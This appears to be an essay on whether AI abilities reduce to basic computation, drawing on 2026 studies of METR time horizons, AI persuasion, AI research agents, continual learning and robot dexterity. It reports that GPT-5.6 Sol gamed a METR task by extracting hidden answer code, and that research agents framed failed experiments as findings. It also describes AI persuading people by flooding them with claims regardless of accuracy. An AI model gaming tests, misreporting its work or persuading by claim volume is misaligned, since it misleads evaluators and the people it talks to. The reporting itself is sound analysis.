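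In January 2026, METR's table listed time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May, the best models had reached the limit of the test, and METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. METR (2026) also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to exploit the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

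Long tasks depend partly on reliability. If a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, it will complete the whole task without a mistake only 37% of the time, because

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If the model also catches and corrects nine out of ten mistakes, its effective error rate falls to 0.1% per step and its chance of finishing rises to 90%. So a modest improvement in checking can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can do. Checking uses familiar operations, such as comparing a result with what the program should have produced, but the model needs feedback to make the comparison. It also has to keep pursuing the right goal throughout. When GPT-5.6 Sol hunted for the hidden answer, it pursued a high score with some ingenuity, but METR had given it a different goal.

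### Thirty-seven claims

Persuasion looks like an ability that the narrow conception clearly leaves out, since it seems to require tact and an understanding of other people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion in 18,978 typed conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research, and they could win up to £1,000.

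The debaters moved people by 8.3 points compared with a conversation about something else, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further. AI also did better than professional fundraisers at getting people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. It raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while the fundraisers raised it by about 7.

Much of the advantage seems to have come from quantity. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. AI conversations contained about 37 checkable claims. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, the number fell to about 12 and AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Human persuaders did no better when they relied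 on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening.

So in these conversations, an apparently social skill depended largely on retrieving information and writing it down quickly. But the number of claims can't fully explain how persuasive people were. Coaching raised the debaters' number of claims by about 1.6, or 54%, which implies that they made only four or five per conversation. They were as persuasive as an AI system that made 12, so each of their claims must have been more persuasive, or something other than claims must have helped them persuade people.

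The setting also favoured information over relationships, because the participants were paid to have a short conversation with a stranger. Someone who has to win over a colleague needs to know what that colleague fears and remembers. AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, though the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Two rejected papers

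Research requires many abilities, and AI systems have some of them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and additional computing for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

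The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computer set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Their hypotheses were much like the researchers' first ideas. But both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents mostly failed at judgement. One planned to spend 42 hours exploring different approaches but settled on one after five hours. They dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments, then presented the failures as findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later considered most serious, but listed them alongside minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats without rethinking the research. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

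They also ignored explicit instructions. Both papers ran over a nine-page limit, which would have led the conference to reject them unread. A language model has no separate part that enforces a page limit, even though following rules is supposed to be what computers do best. It has to keep track of the instruction over days of other work, which these agents failed to do.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, so the failures are less likely to be peculiar to one model.

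In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work. Even if the estimate is accurate, it doesn't contradict Kirgis and colleagues' study, because a large part of AI development is engineering towards a measurable target, which the agents in that study could do.

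METR has since found a similar division. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving quickly at work that a computer can check, but METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

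### Learning on the job

A new employee improves over months by making mistakes and remembering the corrections. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so it starts each job with the same abilities unless someone supplies notes. In 2025 Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions about what went wrong. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the instructions were.

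Changing the weights after each job is difficult because the same weights store many things. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums with 1, such as 1 + 4, and then on sums with 2. As it learned the second set, it quickly lost the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old examples into the new training helps, but it takes a lot of computation for a large model, and someone has to decide which experiences are worth learning from.

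Notes and long texts can partly substitute for learning on the job. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored much higher on unfamiliar games when it could keep its earlier reasoning. But those games are short, and Astra's weights don't change as it plays. Employers could test for learning on the job directly by comparing a system's work in its first week with its work in its fiftieth, with no developer updates in between.

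Such learning would depend mainly on memory, which computation would update. The system would also need feedback that shows which of its actions caused a good or bad result, perhaps months later.

### A hand and a cube

Of the things people find easy, physical skill is where machines have lagged furthest behind. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests long before they could match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. When OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube in 2019, an ordinary program quickly worked out which faces to turn. The hand needed the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice to learn to turn them, and it still finished only about 20% of the hardest scrambles.

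Later robots generalise much better. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that a robot running its π0.5 model could do simple cleaning jobs, such as putting dishes in a sink, in homes that were not in its training data, though it didn't always succeed. A human cleaner does far more than this, and a company's demonstration is better evidence of what its robot can do at its best than of how often it fails.

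Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skill because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and moving parts. But a robot can often do a chore under a person's remote control and fail at it under software control, so the hardware isn't the only problem. Chilson and Schwitzgebel count grasping with five fingers among the abilities that require intelligence, and this seems the better view. The software has to recognise a slipping plate and compute a new grip within a fraction of a second. It also has to have learned how real plates behave, which it can't calculate from a simulation that gets friction wrong.

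### New ingredients or new arrangements?

Recognition, memory, computation and rules contribute a great deal to all five abilities, but each also seems to need something more. Long tasks need goals that last, and all five abilities benefit from feedback from the world. Persuasion usually needs a model of the other person, and research needs judgement about what is worth doing.

A defender of the narrow conception can describe each of these as a combination of the same four operations. A goal is a stored description that the system keeps comparing with its situation. Using feedback means remembering a prediction, observing the result and computing the difference. A model of another person is a procedure for predicting what that person will do, and judgement means computing a value for each option. Engineers have built simple versions of all of these without needing a new kind of component.

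Critics can reply that this lists the parts of the ability without explaining it. The patient EVR could recall and compare restaurants well enough, but still couldn't choose one. A procedure for computing the value of a research idea also needs a standard of value, and the four operations don't determine that standard. People get theirs partly from evolution, upbringing and other people.

The defender has the better case about what these abilities are made of, since nobody has identified a step in them that couldn't be a computation in the broad sense. But a list of internal operations can't account for the effect of feedback, which comes from outside the system. Two systems that start out identical could differ greatly in ability after a year if only one of them had been allowed to try things and see what happened.

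Progress so far fits this explanation. Models have improved fastest in coding and mathematics, where a computer can quickly check millions of attempts during training. They have done worse at choosing research questions, where it may take years to find out whether a choice was good. This suggests that their judgement is limited more by a lack of good feedback than by the lack of some special mechanism, though it doesn't prove that better feedback would be enough.

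### Wrong in both directions

People who hold the narrow conception can underrate AI systems if they treat them as calculators. Even specialists can be too pessimistic about how well these systems do practical work. Before their experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators to predict the results. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents resolved all but one of the errors.

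The narrow conception can also make people overrate a system. If intelligence is only knowledge and quick reasoning, a model with nearly perfect test scores must have almost all of it. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived. Two months later, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test of professional work in eleven fields, including law, finance and chip design, on which the best model scored 12%. The tasks were meant to be very hard, so this doesn't mean AI can do only 12% of professional work. The gap between a score of 99.9% on one test and 12% on another mostly shows how much scores depend on the choice of tasks.

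Extrapolating from a trend in test scores has the same weakness. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's time horizon greatly exaggerate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google, and says that OpenAI's horizon for 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Data from real work is better evidence than a test made of tidy tasks, but it may partly reflect employees' habits, because they decide which tasks to give to AI.

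Other evidence suggests that progress is speeding up. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes a METR investigation at Anthropic that found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Slow growth in the length of real tasks and faster progress overall can both be true if AI speeds up the many short, checkable parts of research while people still make the important choices. Those choices should then eventually limit progress. METR observed no such bottleneck, but Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis from the published report.
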